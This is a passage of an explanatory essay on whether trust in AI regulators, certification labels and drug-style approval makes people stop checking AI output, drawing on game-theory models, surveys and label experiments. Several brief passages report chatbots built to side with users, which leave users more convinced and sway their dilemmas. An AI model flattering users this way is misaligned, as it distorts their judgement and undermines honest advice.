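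On this evidence, people can reasonably stop checking if the regulator's penalties are effective. But in the payoff table, the regulator penalizes every unsafe developer, whether or not any user checks. If it caught only one in five, a penalty of 1 would average 0.2 per unsafe developer. That is less than the 0.5 developers save by skipping safety measures, so they would skip them. Users who hear about large fines may feel protected, but they also need to know how often the regulator imposes them.

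### Who can judge a regulator?

Users who have to judge the regulator may seem no better off than before, because a person who can't tell whether an AI system is safe probably can't tell whether an agency's tests are any good either. Hardwig noted that a layperson who doesn't understand an expert's reasons is also badly placed to say who the real experts are, and that asking a second expert about the first only adds another expert to rely on. O'Neill agrees that there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians.

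Judging a regulator is at least less work than judging every AI system it oversees, because one judgement can stand in for hundreds. Some of the relevant facts are also easier for a layperson to understand than how an AI system works. These include whether the companies under inspection pay the inspector, and whether the inspector has ever withdrawn a product. Hardwig thought that laypeople could sometimes rationally refuse to defer to an expert who had a stake in the answer or was covering for colleagues. Laypeople can use such facts to identify a bad regulator, but not to establish that a regulator's tests are good.

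Another reply is that most people don't have to judge the regulator, as long as some people do. Alalawi and colleagues did not test this, because their model mixes conditional trusters only with people who never adopt. But their model can be extended. If a share s of users trust conditionally, the rest adopt regardless and all developers are safe, the regulator gains s × b_R − c_R from doing its job, where b_R is its funding and c_R is the cost of regulating well. With funding of 2 and a cost of 0.5, the regulator breaks even when a quarter of users are conditional trusters. With a cost of 1.5, the threshold is three-quarters. A few conditional trusters are therefore enough only if good regulation costs little compared with the funding they control. Large buyers count for more than individuals, since a hospital that rejects a badly audited tool stops all its doctors from using it.

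Journalists could do some of the judging. In May 2024 Google's new AI search answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. A post about it went viral, newspapers covered it, and Google made changes after the backlash. Most of Google's users had not tested the answers themselves. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce a game with no government regulator, in which users can follow one of two kinds of media. Good media investigate developers and are usually right about them, but users pay for the information. Bad media are free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

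How many readers it takes to keep developers safe depends on how accurate the good media are. Let q be the chance that their verdict on a developer is correct. From the payoffs in the game, safety pays for the developer when

(2q − 1) × share of users who follow good media × revenue from a sale > extra cost of safety

If a sale brings in 4 and safety costs 0.5, safety pays off for developers once about 16% of users follow media that are right 90% of the time. If the media are right only 60% of the time, about 63% of users must follow them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that developers became unsafe when reporting was too unreliable, or when either good information or safety cost too much. Readers face the same temptation as Bashir's checkers, because once all developers are safe, people who pay for good reporting do worse than people who adopt everything.

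The journalists need a reason to investigate too. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators who can look into either developers or regulators. A commentator who investigates is always right, and one who doesn't has to guess. Right verdicts improve the commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. When users follow the verdicts, investigating pays if

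chance that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained by being right + reputation lost by being wrong) > cost of investigating

A commentator decides whether to investigate much as a user decides whether a check is worth its cost, but with reputation at stake instead of money. If almost every developer is safe, a commentator's guess will nearly always be right, so there is little reason to investigate. If readers never find out who was right, commentators gain no reputation from good work. O'Neill made a similar complaint about newspapers in 2002, arguing that reporting readers cannot assess is a disaster for people trying to place trust with care. Relying on journalists to watch the regulator therefore works only if somebody can tell good journalism from bad.

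### What the games can't show about real people

These games show how incentives could work, but the players are equations or software agents, and the researchers chose the payoffs instead of measuring them. Alalawi and colleagues call for tests against real-world evidence. Three of their simplifications matter especially for over-reliance.

In the game, users who trust conditionally always know whether a regulator is diligent, and nobody has a high opinion of a lax one, so misplaced confidence can't arise. If only half of users were discerning, and they recognised a lax regulator only half the time, a lax regulator with funding of 2 would lose a quarter of it, or 0.5, which is exactly what it saves by cutting corners. If people noticed any less than that, the regulator would gain by being lax. Surveys would have to measure how much the public knows about AI regulators.

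Users in all these games also learn from results, by copying whoever is doing better or repeating what has worked for them. To learn this way, they have to find out when an AI system has failed. A job applicant rejected by faulty software may never hear about the error. A doctor who has stopped checking may do well for years before a rare mistake harms a patient, and in the meantime colleagues will see only the time saved. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for incidents being only partly visible. Where failures are rare or hidden, people could go on copying careless users for much longer than in the simulations.

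Finally, developers in the games are either safe or unsafe, whereas a real AI system can meet every official requirement and still give some wrong answers. A regulator may have good grounds for approving an antidepressant tool that is right 95% of the time. The GP could infer from the approval that the tool is worth using, but not whether it is right about a particular patient.

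## The case that regulators have little to do with over-reliance

Both arguments so far assume that people have a regulator in mind when they decide whether to check an AI system, but many may not. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 83% knew of no law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. A sceptic can argue that rules people have never heard of are unlikely to make them less careful. On this view, people over-rely on AI because the answer reads well, the deadline is close, or the tool was right the last ten times, so they would check just as much if a regulator lost half its staff.

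People can have confidence in rules they don't know, though. On average across four statements, 43% of respondents agreed that the regulation and safeguards around AI are adequate. Even if everyone who knew of any rules agreed, about a quarter of the sample must have agreed without knowing of any. Like the doctors in Singapore, they may have assumed that somebody was checking. The sceptic therefore needs evidence that people over-rely on AI even when no regulator is involved.

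### Over-reliance with no regulator involved

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment with real payoffs in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it. Participants followed the advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, which often left them and others worse off.

The team had outlined an experiment the year before in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023). In the game it describes, one player can keep a sum of money or hand all of it to a partner. Money handed over triples, and the partner then either keeps everything or returns half. Players get a new partner every round. In one round, the first player receives a recommendation based on the new partner's past decisions, which the researchers attribute to either an AI or an expert.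 A control group plays without advice.

Suppose the sum is £10. A player who hands it over gets back £15 if the partner is fair and nothing otherwise, so handing it over is worthwhile only if the chance of a fair partner is above two-thirds. If the partner has been fair in one round out of five, the player gets back £3 on average, so following an AI's recommendation to hand over the money loses an average of £7. Wrong advice to keep the money hurts the partner as well as the player, because a fair partner misses out on £15.

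Players in this design get advice only once, so they can't have learned from experience that it is reliable, and no approval or certificate is involved. People can evidently over-rely on AI even when no regulator is involved, but regulators could still add to the problem.

Other experiments have identified more of these immediate causes. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a selective survey of experiments in economics published in June, describes several:

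- **Deference to algorithms.** Chevrier and colleagues found that participants were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result.
- **Time pressure.** Jung and Seiter found that people in a hurry had less confidence in their own forecasts and relied more on an algorithm's.
- **Past success.** Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that people relied more on AI after feedback on performance. In an experiment by Germann and Merkle, investors cared more about an algorithm's returns than about whether a human or a machine had produced them, but struggled to tell skill from luck.
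- **Flattery.** Cheng and colleagues found that AI that sides with its users leaves them more convinced that they are right.
- **Blame.** Hüholt and Szech gave participants moral choices that affected real donations. They handed these choices to an AI more often than to another person, apparently because it let them shift responsibility.

None of these causes depends on what people think of regulators. They don't always produce over-reliance, either. When schools in Ghana screened teachers, human evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and did worse than full automation. Leib and colleagues found that people followed an AI's advice to be dishonest about equally often whether or not they knew it came from an AI, which is some evidence against the idea that the word "AI" is enough to persuade people. Irlenbusch concludes that people rely on AI selectively, depending on the setting, and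 counts institutions as part of that setting.

One experiment in the survey suggests that official rules can make people less guarded. In a large field experiment, Godinho de Matos and Adjerid found that people allowed more use of their data when consent requests complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and so gave them more information and control. Irlenbusch asks whether people understood the consequences better or felt "reassurance produced by the appearance of control". The experiment concerned data sharing, not AI advice, but it recorded what people did, which opinion surveys can't.

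### Unchecked output at work

Among employees who use AI at work, 66% told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Some had done so only rarely, but 42% had done so at least sometimes. 72% also said they had put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it.

Employees under more strain used AI more complacently, with a correlation of 0.31. This gives the sceptic only modest support, because it means strain and complacency share just under 10% of their variation. Confidence in regulators could account for some of the remaining variation in complacency.

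Changes over time also give the sceptic some support. In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, employees' average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, although more of them were using it. The average rating of AI regulation was 4.0 both times. The researchers suggest that employees lost trust because they had seen AI make things up. If so, their experience of AI changed their trust without any change in the average opinion of the rules. Opinions did shift within some countries, however, and the share of people who thought the rules adequate tended to fall in nine of the 17.

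Trust in AI does seem to affect whether people check its answers. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Dolan (2026) reports on a Wharton School paper that found people tend to adopt an AI's answers without thinking critically. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. If trust in AI leads people to give up their own judgement, regulators could still contribute to over-reliance by raising that trust.

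### Does trust spread from regulators to AI?

Researchers call the spread of trust from one party to another trust transfer. The best-known evidence for it in AI comes from the same 47-country survey. Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of what goes with trust in AI, in which a larger coefficient means a stronger link:

| Driver | Link with trust in AI |
|---|---|
| Belief in current safeguards, and confidence in the organisations developing and using AI | 0.62 |
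| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI and training | 0.11 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 |

The 0.62 is weaker support for trust transfer than it looks, because the measure behind it covers much more than regulators. It combines views on the adequacy of laws and safeguards with confidence that universities, hospitals, technology companies, other businesses and governments will develop and use AI in the public's interest. Someone who trusts their hospital but has no confidence in regulators could still contribute to the 0.62.

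In the same survey, the perceived adequacy of regulation alone correlated at 0.67 with trust in AI and at 0.45 with using it. Some of the correlation with trust arises because the questions overlap. One of the four statements about regulation is that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with AI, and agreeing with that is nearly the same as saying that you trust AI.

A survey in China comes closer to isolating the effect of confidence in AI's overseers. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) asked 405 people who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products how far they trusted the government's handling of AI, for instance whether the officials responsible were trustworthy. They compared trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with trust in ChatGPT. The table gives scores out of 5 for people whose trust in the government's handling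 of AI was one standard deviation below or above average.

| | Low trust in government | High trust in government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: competence and reliability | 3.36 | 3.81 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT: competence and reliability | 3.38 | 3.62 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek: emotional trust | 3.20 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT: emotional trust | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |

China restricts access to ChatGPT, and people there often use VPNs to reach it, so trust in Chinese officials gives them no reason to think ChatGPT is reliable. Yet Huang and colleagues found that people who trusted officials more also gave ChatGPT higher scores. These people may be more trusting in general, or may tend to give high scores in surveys. Scores for DeepSeek rose more with trust in officials than scores for ChatGPT did, by an extra 0.21 for competence and 0.34 for emotional trust. This is better evidence that trust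 in officials carries over to AI systems, although national pride could produce the same pattern. The sample leaned towards young students, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone followed a wrong answer.

General trust in the state doesn't seem to carry over to AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared Denmark and Romania, the EU countries where the largest and smallest shares of people use generative AI. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes tended to trust their national parliament, compared with 25% of Romanians. Yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, at 4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale. This fits the view that regulators have little to do with over-reliance, but Romanians also rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate, at 4.2 against 3.7, so trust in AI may depend on confidence in AI's overseers in particular. Two countries can't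 settle this, and the Romanian sample contained more graduates (56% against 45%), who tend to trust AI more.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) argues that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. Distrust of institutions can even make AI more attractive, for example to someone who thinks officials are corrupt and hopes a machine would be fairer. If some people trust AI because they trust its overseers and others because they distrust human decision-makers, a survey that averages the two groups could find almost no link between trust in institutions and trust in AI, even though both groups' trust in AI depends on how they view institutions.

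Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of whether someone thought AI was good for humanity, and it was among the leading predictors in every country. However, the question was about humanity's future, and a person can be hopeful about that and still check a chatbot's arithmetic.

For *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education*, Braun and Khafizov (2026) surveyed students and staff at a large teacher-training university. In their statistical models, based on 1,254 people, those who found the university's AI rules clearer trusted AI more (a standardised coefficient of 0.223) but did not use it more (−0.002). Finding AI useful was more strongly associated with both trust (0.402) and use (0.322).

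The −0.002 is for people with the same level of trust, so clear rules could still increase use by increasing trust. That effect would be only about 0.02 (0.223 × 0.106), because trust had a coefficient of just 0.106 with use. The sceptic can fairly say that people at this university used AI because it helped them. But these were the university's own rules, not a regulator's. The survey also measured how often people used AI to draft, summarise and find ideas, so it could miss people who were reassured by clear rules and used AI just as often but checked it less.

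### Why correlations can't settle the matter

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and reported that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems. But nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys, and only 12.4% used survey experiments. Most of this research can therefore show that people who think well of regulators also trust AI, but can't explain why.

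A trusting disposition could produce both opinions. If it correlates at a with confidence in regulation and at b with trust in AI, and nothing else connects the two, they will correlate with each other at

a × b

In the English evidence mentioned earlier, the link between trusting other people and trusting automation was about 0.45. If b is 0.45, a × b can't exceed 0.45 even if a is 1, well short of the 0.67 in the 47-country survey. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different questions, but it suggests that a trusting disposition isn't the whole explanation. The difference could come from optimism about technology, the overlapping questions, or a real effect of regulators.

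Trust in AI could also shape people's views of regulation. People who enjoy using AI may conclude that its regulators are doing a decent job, even if they know nothing about them. The coefficients in the 47-country survey can't rule this out, because Gillespie and colleagues chose the direction of influence in their model based on earlier research. A model in which trust affects views of regulation might fit the same answers just as well.

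In their workplace data, employees whose organisation had banned generative AI were the most likely to report using AI against the rules or uploading sensitive material (67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy). The bans may have failed to prevent misuse, but this correlation doesn't establish that they caused it. An employer might have imposed a ban because staff were already misusing AI, and where there is no policy there are fewer rules to break.

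### Where the three positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, to which each position gives a different answer:

| | Trust replaces people's own checks | Leaning on a regulator is reasonable | Regulators have little to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do official signals, such as approvals and labels, reduce checking? | Yes, and more errors get through | Yes, and this saves effort if the regulator is good | Hardly; workload, fluency and experience matter more |
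| Do people read more into approval than it says? | Yes, so they relax about things nobody assessed | This does little harm if the rules cover what people use | Perhaps, but it rarely affects what they do |
| Does confidence track what regulators can do? | Often not, so people relax under weak regulators | It has to, at least among enough users and buyers | It makes little difference either way |
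| Can information correct misplaced confidence? | Only if people connect it with the system they are using | Yes, and bad regulators then lose support | It may change opinions, but not checking |

The positions also lead to different remedies. If official signals reduce checking, regulators must be careful about what their approval implies. If the signals have no such effect, it would do more good to give a GP who has ten minutes per patient more time, or to design tools that make errors easier to spot. Finding out which is right requires experiments rather than opinion surveys, because people may not know why they skipped a check.

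## What experiments with certified and labelled AI have found

Researchers can't easily change which regulator people have, so they test the effect of labels instead. In a typical experiment, everyone reads about the same AI system, and a randomly chosen group is also told that independent experts have certified it. The two groups should be about equally trusting to begin with, so if those who saw the label trust the system more, the label is probably the reason. Most of these experiments ask people how much they trust a system or would like to use it. Only a few look at what people do with its output, which is what matters for over-reliance.

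### Do labels raise trust?

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (a medical diagnosis, a loan or a job application) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both systems from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and then rated them again as if both systems had the label.

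| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The increases were larger when the stakes were high, and 71% of participants said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. But each participant gave two ratings, and only the label differed between them, so participants could easily guess what the researchers expected.

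The label was a real one, developed by the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation that also paid part of the survey's costs. Auditors award it to digital services that meet 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The reliability criteria require the provider to safeguard the continuity of the service, for example, but a patient could easily take "reliability" to mean that the AI's diagnoses are usually right. In interviews with 12 other people, some pointed out that the label came with no accuracy figures and could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 indicated that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected.

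In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of repeated ratings by comparing people who saw a label with others who didn't. Their main scenario was a fictional AI called MyJob that decides which applicants get an interview. They tested two labels. The simple one was a plain mark of trustworthy AI, and the detailed one also listed seven requirements drawn up by an EU expert group. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label, on a seven-point scale.

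| | Participants | Trust in the AI's competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| Study 2, simple label | 232 in all | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| Study 2, detailed label | (same study) | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| Study 3, detailed label | 846 | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The researchers recruited people for the first two studies through social media and direct messages, and most lived in Germany. For the third, they used a sample that matched the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised trust less than a third as much in this sample as it had in the second study. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to how the public would respond, though it is still a substantial effect for a label people had never seen before.

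Other experiments have found no such effect. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems. In an experiment with 436 people and an AI that recommended breakfasts, average trust was 3.86 with a seal and 3.89 without, according to a summary of *Explained or Certified?* by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI. Explaining how the system worked helped people understand it but did not increase their trust.

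Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested a much stronger form of assurance. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group read only that the adviser was an AI. A second read that a reliable agency had certified the AI's processes as unbiased. A third read that the AI had undergone formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement for every possible input. Such a proof could show, for instance, that the system never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious investor. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

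These differences had almost no effect on trust, although the type of assurance people read about did affect how well they felt they understood the adviser. If trust followed the strength of the evidence, a proof should have raised it more than a certificate, and a certificate more than no assurance. Wischnewski and colleagues had already found that people most wanted seals for verified systems, although they understood these seals least.

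### Why the results differ

Low stakes may partly explain the breakfast result, since a bad breakfast does little harm, but they can't be the whole explanation. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, the label raised trust in a music recommender about as much as in MyJob. Tausch and colleagues found almost no effect in an experiment involving an inheritance.

The information given with the label probably matters more. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a foundation specialising in AI had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. In their third study, they also told everyone who saw an unlabelled system that it had not received a label. These statements make certification hard to overlook and present its absence as a shortcoming. The breakfast seal was new, and no well-known institution backed it. Most people would see only a small mark on a real product,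 with no explanation, which is closer to the breakfast experiment.

Another possibility is that labels do little for systems that people already trust. Tausch and colleagues mention a proposed "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness above which a label adds nothing. The Swiss survey partly fits this idea, because ratings rose least for the low-stakes systems, which people already rated highly. If the idea is right, labels mostly persuade people who doubt AI and have little effect on those most at risk of relying on it too much.

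Who issues a certificate or label also matters. When 203 people in Germany compared invented certificates that differed in several respects, the certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy an AI seemed. The criteria and frequency of certification had moderate effects, and certification by the company itself had almost none. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted the government to award labels, 37% a non-governmental organisation, and only 5% a company. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also liked the idea of a central issuer, although some were sceptical of regulation.

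In the 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, people who trusted the institution behind the seal did trust the AI more. This is consistent with trust transfer, and Scharowski and colleagues describe certifiers as "trust surrogates" for people who can't judge a system themselves. But the study didn't vary participants' trust in the institution, so, like the surveys, it can't show that this trust caused them to trust the AI. The German comparison is better evidence of causation because the researchers chose which certifier people saw, but it measured only how trustworthy the systems seemed.

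*Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, an interview study with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, found that the lay users viewed certification more positively than the experts did, according to OwnYourAI's summary. If this difference holds more widely, labels most reassure the people who are least able to find errors themselves. Both groups wanted independent certifiers.

### What people make of a missing label

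A label on one AI system can also lower people's opinion of another that has none. In their third study, de Almeida and colleagues had every participant rate two AI systems, in random order. Half saw a label on one of the systems, and half saw no labels. The other system was unlabelled for everyone. Participants who also rated a labelled system gave this unlabelled one an average of 3.92 for competence, against 4.21 among those who saw no labels, and rated their intention to use it at 3.03, against 3.32.

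This wariness is the opposite of the carelessness that Viscusi thought had spread to medicines without childproof caps. Labels might protect people by making them more wary of uncertified AI. However, participants had read that the system "has not received a certification label", which companies are unlikely to print on their products.

People seem to assume that a product without a trustworthiness label is about average. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. They rated products without a label about the same as those with the middle grade, so a product that deserved the lowest grade would benefit from having no label. Pfeuffer notes that people often assume without good reason that safeguards are in place for AI products,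 for instance in healthcare.

Warnings can have a more harmful side effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 1,354 participants, found that labelling AI-generated images made false claims more believable when the claims appeared beside unlabelled images made by humans. The label shows only how an image was made, and a genuine photograph of one flood can illustrate a false story about another, but participants seem to have treated the missing label as a sign that the story was true. The CHI 2026 map's review of the paper describes the danger as labels becoming a shortcut that moves people's errors elsewhere.

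Labels that mark good products made people trust unlabelled systems less, whereas warning labels made people believe unlabelled material more, because they took the absence of a warning as a good sign. A regulator's public actions resemble warning labels if people hear mainly about the systems it bans or fines. People may then assume that it has checked every other system and found nothing wrong.

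More information about quality can also keep people from relying on AI too little. In an experiment presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, participants chose whether to use AI systems in a simulated market. The researchers varied how many systems were of low quality and how much sellers had to disclose, and compared participants' choices with those of an ideal decision-maker who updates beliefs correctly. Too little information about quality held back adoption, and even partial disclosure could help people choose more efficiently. An accurate label may therefore reduce under-reliance, so not every rise in use should be counted as harm.

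### What happens when people use a certified system

In their 2026 paper *Certified But Imperfect*, Wischnewski and colleagues then tested whether the effect of certification lasts after people have used a system. According to OwnYourAI's summary, 644 people used an AI system online to identify bacterial infestation. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. Participants rated their trust and vigilance before and after using it.

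Before use, trust averaged 3.53 for the certified system and 3.19 for the uncertified one, or about 11% higher with certification. The vigilance people expected to exercise averaged 3.67 and 3.87 respectively, or about 5% lower with certification. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing substitution, because a randomly assigned certificate reduced people's stated readiness to check. But the reduction was small, and people who hadn't yet seen any output could report only what they intended to do. The flood studies also give a reason for caution, because residents' feelings of safety differed far more than their plans.

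After people had used the system, its certification no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and its reliability was the strongest predictor of both. When the system was unreliable, certification still lowered trust indirectly, because people had expected more of a certified system and were more disappointed when it failed. An official mark on a poor product may therefore raise trust at first but later lead to a larger loss of trust than if the product had no mark.

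After participants had decided how much of the inheritance to invest, Tausch and colleagues told them whether the investment had succeeded or failed. The outcome substantially changed participants' ratings of the adviser's trustworthiness and dependability, whereas certification and verification had barely affected those ratings.

Personal experience with an AI system can be a worse guide to its reliability than a certificate, because a few results can make any adviser look better or worse than it is. If a medical AI is right 95% of the time but a doctor sees it fail on the first patient, the doctor may reject a lot of good advice afterwards. A careful certifier who has tested the system on thousands of cases knows much more about it than someone who has seen one result. Experience is a better guide than a certificate only if people see enough cases and find out which outputs were wrong.

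### Did certification improve reliance?

Certification also helped people follow correct advice more often, particularly when the system was unreliable. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but appropriate reliance also means rejecting incorrect advice, which this measure doesn't cover.

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. A low figure indicates under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the AI's advice was wrong. A low figure indicates over-reliance. A certificate that made people more willing to switch regardless of whether the advice was right would raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

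Suppose a participant and an AI disagree about whether each of 20 images shows an infestation. The AI is right about 10 and the participant about the other 10. A certificate raises how often the participant switches to the AI's answer from 50% to 70%, but doesn't make the participant any better at telling good advice from bad.

| | No certificate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer (of 10) | 5 | 7 |
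| Switches to the AI's wrong answer (of 10) | 5 | 7 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 30% |
| Correct final answers (of 20) | 10 | 10 |

The certificate raises relative AI reliance by 20 percentage points but does not make the participant more accurate. With a worse system, the added reliance would lower accuracy. If the AI were right about only 5 of the 20 images, the participant would answer 10 correctly without the certificate and 8 with it.

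The real participants may have done better than this invented one. The certificate could have led them to reconsider advice they would otherwise have dismissed, without making them more likely to accept wrong advice. The reported gain concerns correct advice, so it fits either possibility. To tell whether certification caused over-reliance, one would need to compare relative self-reliance for the certified and uncertified systems.

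### When trust changes and behaviour doesn't

Other evidence suggests that a change in trust often has little effect on what people do. Tausch and colleagues measured both how much money people handed over and how they felt about the adviser. The median sum was 30% higher with the verified AI, but this difference was only descriptive, and they concluded that overall the assurances had next to no effect.

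In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to side with them. Labels disclosing this slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on how far it swayed them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people in which disclaimers and similar measures sometimes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

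There is also evidence that trust and credibility affect behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, people's initial trust in an AI predicted both over-reliance and under-reliance. In other experiments, people judged what a scene contained after seeing suggestions from AI or human sources whose credibility the researchers varied. Participants conformed more to the credible sources, and they paid more attention to a source's accuracy when they were less able to judge the scene themselves.

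That last result gives some support for relying on a regulator, because people who can't judge a case themselves seem to pay more attention to who is advising them. But they could do so because the experiment gave them information about the source's accuracy, and an AI certificate rarely comes with information about how often the certifier is wrong.

### A label is not the same as confidence in a regulator

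All these experiments use a label, a certificate or a source's reputation as a stand-in for confidence in a regulator. A label belongs to one product and appears just when the person is thinking about that product. The substitution argument is about a broader belief that may be in the background whenever a person uses AI. The GP who expected to trust the antidepressant tool, for example, had not seen any label.

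This background belief could explain some of the null results. If everyone in an experiment already assumes that some authority keeps bad AI off the market, people shown an unlabelled system would check it as little as people shown a labelled one. The researchers would find no difference and might conclude that official approval doesn't matter, even though both groups had stopped checking because they assumed the AI had it. Pfeuffer's finding that people treat unlabelled products as average makes this explanation more plausible. The failure of a seal to raise trust is therefore weak evidence against substitution.

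None of the experiments described here changed people's confidence in a regulator and then recorded whether they checked the AI's output. In 2024, Wischnewski and colleagues measured how much people already trusted the issuer. In *Certified But Imperfect*, they varied certification and asked about vigilance. The German researchers varied the certifier and asked for ratings. The experiments on credible sources recorded conformity but involved no regulator.

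A suitable experiment would not be difficult to run. Everyone would use the same AI system, with the same planted errors and the same official label. One group would first read that the regulator tests every product and has withdrawn several. The other would read that it has few staff and relies on manufacturers' reports. Participants could open the evidence behind any output, which would take time or reduce their pay. The researchers would count how often participants checked the evidence and how many wrong outputs they followed. By the usual statistical formula, about 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in checking from 50% to 40%. The total, about 780, is slightly fewer than de Almeida and colleagues recruited for their third study.

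Even a good experiment of this kind would differ from everyday use, because most participants spend only a few minutes with a system, whereas a doctor may use one for years. Over that time, a label could lose its influence as people stop noticing it, or people who at first checked the system's output slightly less because of the label could make a habit of it.

The stakes are usually low too. A participant who misidentifies an infestation on a screen harms nobody. Under the decision rule, a label should reduce checking most when the stakes are moderate, and experiments with small payments or imaginary inheritances reveal little about such cases. Participants also know that researchers are studying them, which may make them more careful than they would be at work.

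Feedback is probably the most important difference between the experiment and use outside the laboratory, where many errors are never discovered. Participants in *Certified But Imperfect* could learn how reliable the system was while they used it, so experience could replace the certificate as the basis of their trust.

In the earlier example of checking, the error rate was 1% under an effective regulator and 8% under an ineffective one. Suppose the user is 90% sure that the regulator is effective, but is wrong. If the user notices every error immediately, the first one appears after 12 or 13 outputs on average. If it appears on the twelfth, after 11 correct outputs, the user's confidence should fall to about 72%. That is below the 83% threshold, so the user starts checking again.

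If only one error in ten comes to light, the user will see about 125 outputs on average before hearing of one, and about nine other errors will have gone unnoticed. If the user has taken the silence about all the other outputs as a sign that they were correct, the user's confidence in the regulator will by then be above 99.9%, and a single error will hardly reduce it.

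## What people take drug approval to mean

Research on drug approval can show how people treat an official approval they have known all their lives, which experiments with unfamiliar AI labels can't. Americans have seen the FDA's approval on medicines for decades, and many think it means more than the agency intends. In *Women's Health Information-Seeking Experiences and Preferences for Health Communications on FDA-Regulated Products*, an interview study, one participant said, "Do I know what the FDA is? No. But I trust it". The participant trusted the agency because its name had always been there on food and in medical facilities. Others trusted it less because they suspected it of financial ties to drug companies.

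### What the FDA has judged

The FDA approves a drug only if it judges that the benefits outweigh the harms. Schwartz and Woloshin stress in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* that the benefits may still be small and some serious side effects unknown. Trials of a new drug typically last about 14 weeks and include about 450 patients. For almost half of new drugs, the only evidence of benefit comes from a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as cholesterol or tumour size that is supposed to predict how patients will feel or how long they will live.

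Sometimes the prediction is wrong, or nobody finds out whether it was right. Over two decades, the FDA approved 24 drugs for 42 uses in breast cancer. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of those uses have been shown to lengthen patients' lives, by a median of 2.8 months, and 14% have been shown to improve quality of life.

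Small trials also miss rare harms. Suppose that a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000. Even if all 450 patients in a trial take the drug, the chance that none of them suffers it is

0.999^450 ≈ 64%

If a drug harms 1 in 1,000 of the people who take it, a trial would need about 3,000 patients on the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If a million people use the drug after it is approved, about 1,000 of them will be harmed. The FDA can therefore do its job well and still approve drugs that turn out to be dangerous.

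### Misreadings and choices

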